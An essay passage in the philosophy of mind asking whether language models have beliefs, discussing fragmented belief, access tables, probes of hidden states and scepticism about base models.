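People also give conflicting evidence of what they believe. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) discusses Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that the races are equally intelligent. But her spontaneous reactions are systematically racist, and when she helps to choose a new office manager, no black applicant seems to her the most intelligent, even if one is. Schwitzgebel calls this "in-between" belief, because some of her dispositions fit a belief in equality and others don't.

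Tamar Szabó Gendler treats some such cases differently. In one of her examples, a traveller who has left her wallet at home borrows money from a friend, then reaches for the wallet to put the money away. Gendler says that the traveller believes the wallet is at home, and calls the state behind the automatic movement an "alief". The request for a loan responds to evidence about where the wallet is, but the movement doesn't.

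Juliet's reactions are part of her behaviour and affect whom she hires, but a probe's reading of a model's hidden states isn't something the model does. This makes it misleading to compare the model's answers with what Juliet says, and its hidden states with what she really thinks.

A closer parallel is van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that language models' direct answers gave one current year while their verbs implied another. Only the direct answers usually changed when the prompt gave a different year. This resembles Gendler's asymmetry and would favour treating the direct answer as the belief, unless the models were just repeating the year in the prompt.

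### Different information for different tasks

Elga and Rayo think it is a mistake to ask what an agent believes without saying what the agent is doing. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the second lets us quickly find out whose number we have. Memory can work similarly. Their character Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H, but if they ask who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

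They describe such an agent with an "access table", which lists the information available to it in each kind of situation. Suppose our model gives the right latitude when asked about each city separately, and correctly says which one has longer days in June. Its table might look like this.

| Task | Information available |
|---|---|
| Give each city's latitude | Portland is at 45.5° north and Toronto at 43.7° |
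| Say which city has longer days in June | Portland is further north |
| Say which city is further north | Toronto is further north |

We can accept the table without choosing one row as the model's real view. In a case that Elga and Rayo adapt from Lewis, a man called Andy treats Charing Cross Road in London as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, and north to south when he goes there by train. Each journey makes sense given the map he uses for it.

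Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a beardless face, and a second witness who does the reverse. Calling both witnesses confused, or saying that they have contradictory beliefs, doesn't tell us what each will do. To predict that, we need to know which information each uses for which task. This is the best argument for access tables, and it applies equally to a model that answers differently depending on the question.

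Each row of the table describes a task, and reading a model's hidden states doesn't give it a task, so the internal map has no row. Elga and Rayo also stress that access tables don't specify how an agent stores its information. They mention a patient with brain damage who can't say how a slot is tilted, or hold a card at the same angle, but can easily post the card through it. If scientists had found the slot's angle in a recording of her brain, they would still have needed to test what she could do with that information. An accurate map in a model's hidden states would not add a row to its table, though it might explain why some of the rows are correct.

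A single correct row also isn't enough for a belief. Elga and Rayo reject the idea that an agent believes whatever information it can use for at least one purpose. They think we should attribute a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour we associate with that belief. Two of our model's three rows favour Portland, so it would probably be an in-between case of belief.

Critics worry that access tables can fit any behaviour, because we can always add another row. If every change of wording got its own row, the table would be a list of the model's answers. Elga and Rayo reply that a good table must account for as much behaviour as possible while remaining reasonably systematic. The differences among GPT-3's maps of the same concepts might justify separate rows for listing features and rating similarity, but not for two ways of phrasing the same request.

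The model might also have one set of latitudes and fail to compare them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about a chess player who overlooks that a move allows an easy checkmate. The player fails to access the information rather than lacking it. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, propose a theory in which obvious consequences become available as an agent's attention shifts. We could test this by having the model write down both latitudes before it compares the cities. If it then answered "Portland", its original mistake probably came from not using information it had. If it still answered "Toronto", it would have failed to draw an obvious conclusion from the latitudes it had just written.

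### Whether a text predictor has beliefs at all

A more sceptical position is that neither map is a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that we can learn from a system that doesn't know anything itself. We can work out from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, even though the snow has no beliefs about them.

Hofweber and colleagues are willing to grant that a model's hidden states represent the world, but they doubt that those states aim at truth, as beliefs do. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with merely imagining it. They argue that a base model's internal states serve only to help predict text. A false but simple picture of the world would serve that purpose well if it predicted the text better.

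A common reply to sceptics is that a system can track truth as a means to another goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet we came to have many true beliefs. This counters the claim that a text predictor can't represent what is true. It is less effective against Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a base model may have a largely accurate picture of the world and deny only that the picture is defective when it is false.

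Their scepticism is mostly limited to base models. Human feedback can reward truthful answers, and they argue that this can give a model's internal states truth as one of their aims. Giving the model a camera, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. They concede that human feedback may connect a model only to what its raters believe.

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues measure how strongly a model believes a statement from its answers. Their measure works like P(True), except that it counts every way of agreeing or disagreeing instead of one word for each. If the model has a 56% chance of agreeing that Toronto is further north, a 14% chance of disagreeing and a 30% chance of avoiding the question, its degree of belief is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.14), or 0.8. By this measure, what the model believes depends only on its answers,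 not on the hidden map. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the measure won't work for a model that can lie, and they leave open whether anyone can understand a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces.

They also explain why a model that aims at truth should be consistent. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the statement that Portland is further north and, when asked separately, 0.6 to the statement that it isn't. We can score each probability by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. The total is 0.45 if Portland is further north and 0.65 if it isn't. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, which is better in either case. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that inconsistent probabilities can always be improved in this way. A base model has no similar reason to be consistent,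 because the text it learns to predict contains contradictions.

If Hofweber and colleagues are right, Gurnee and Tegmark's maps came from models that probably had no beliefs, since Llama-2's base versions learned only to predict text. The geometry may change very little when a model acquires beliefs. In Cacioli's study, Llama's hidden states for numbers fitted a logarithmic scale about equally well before and after tuning. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the same arrangement could become a belief without changing, because whether a state is a belief depends on the function it has acquired. But tuning can give an internal map the function of being true only if the map helps to produce the answers that developers reward, so a map that plays no part in the model's answers about Portland could not acquire that function from them.
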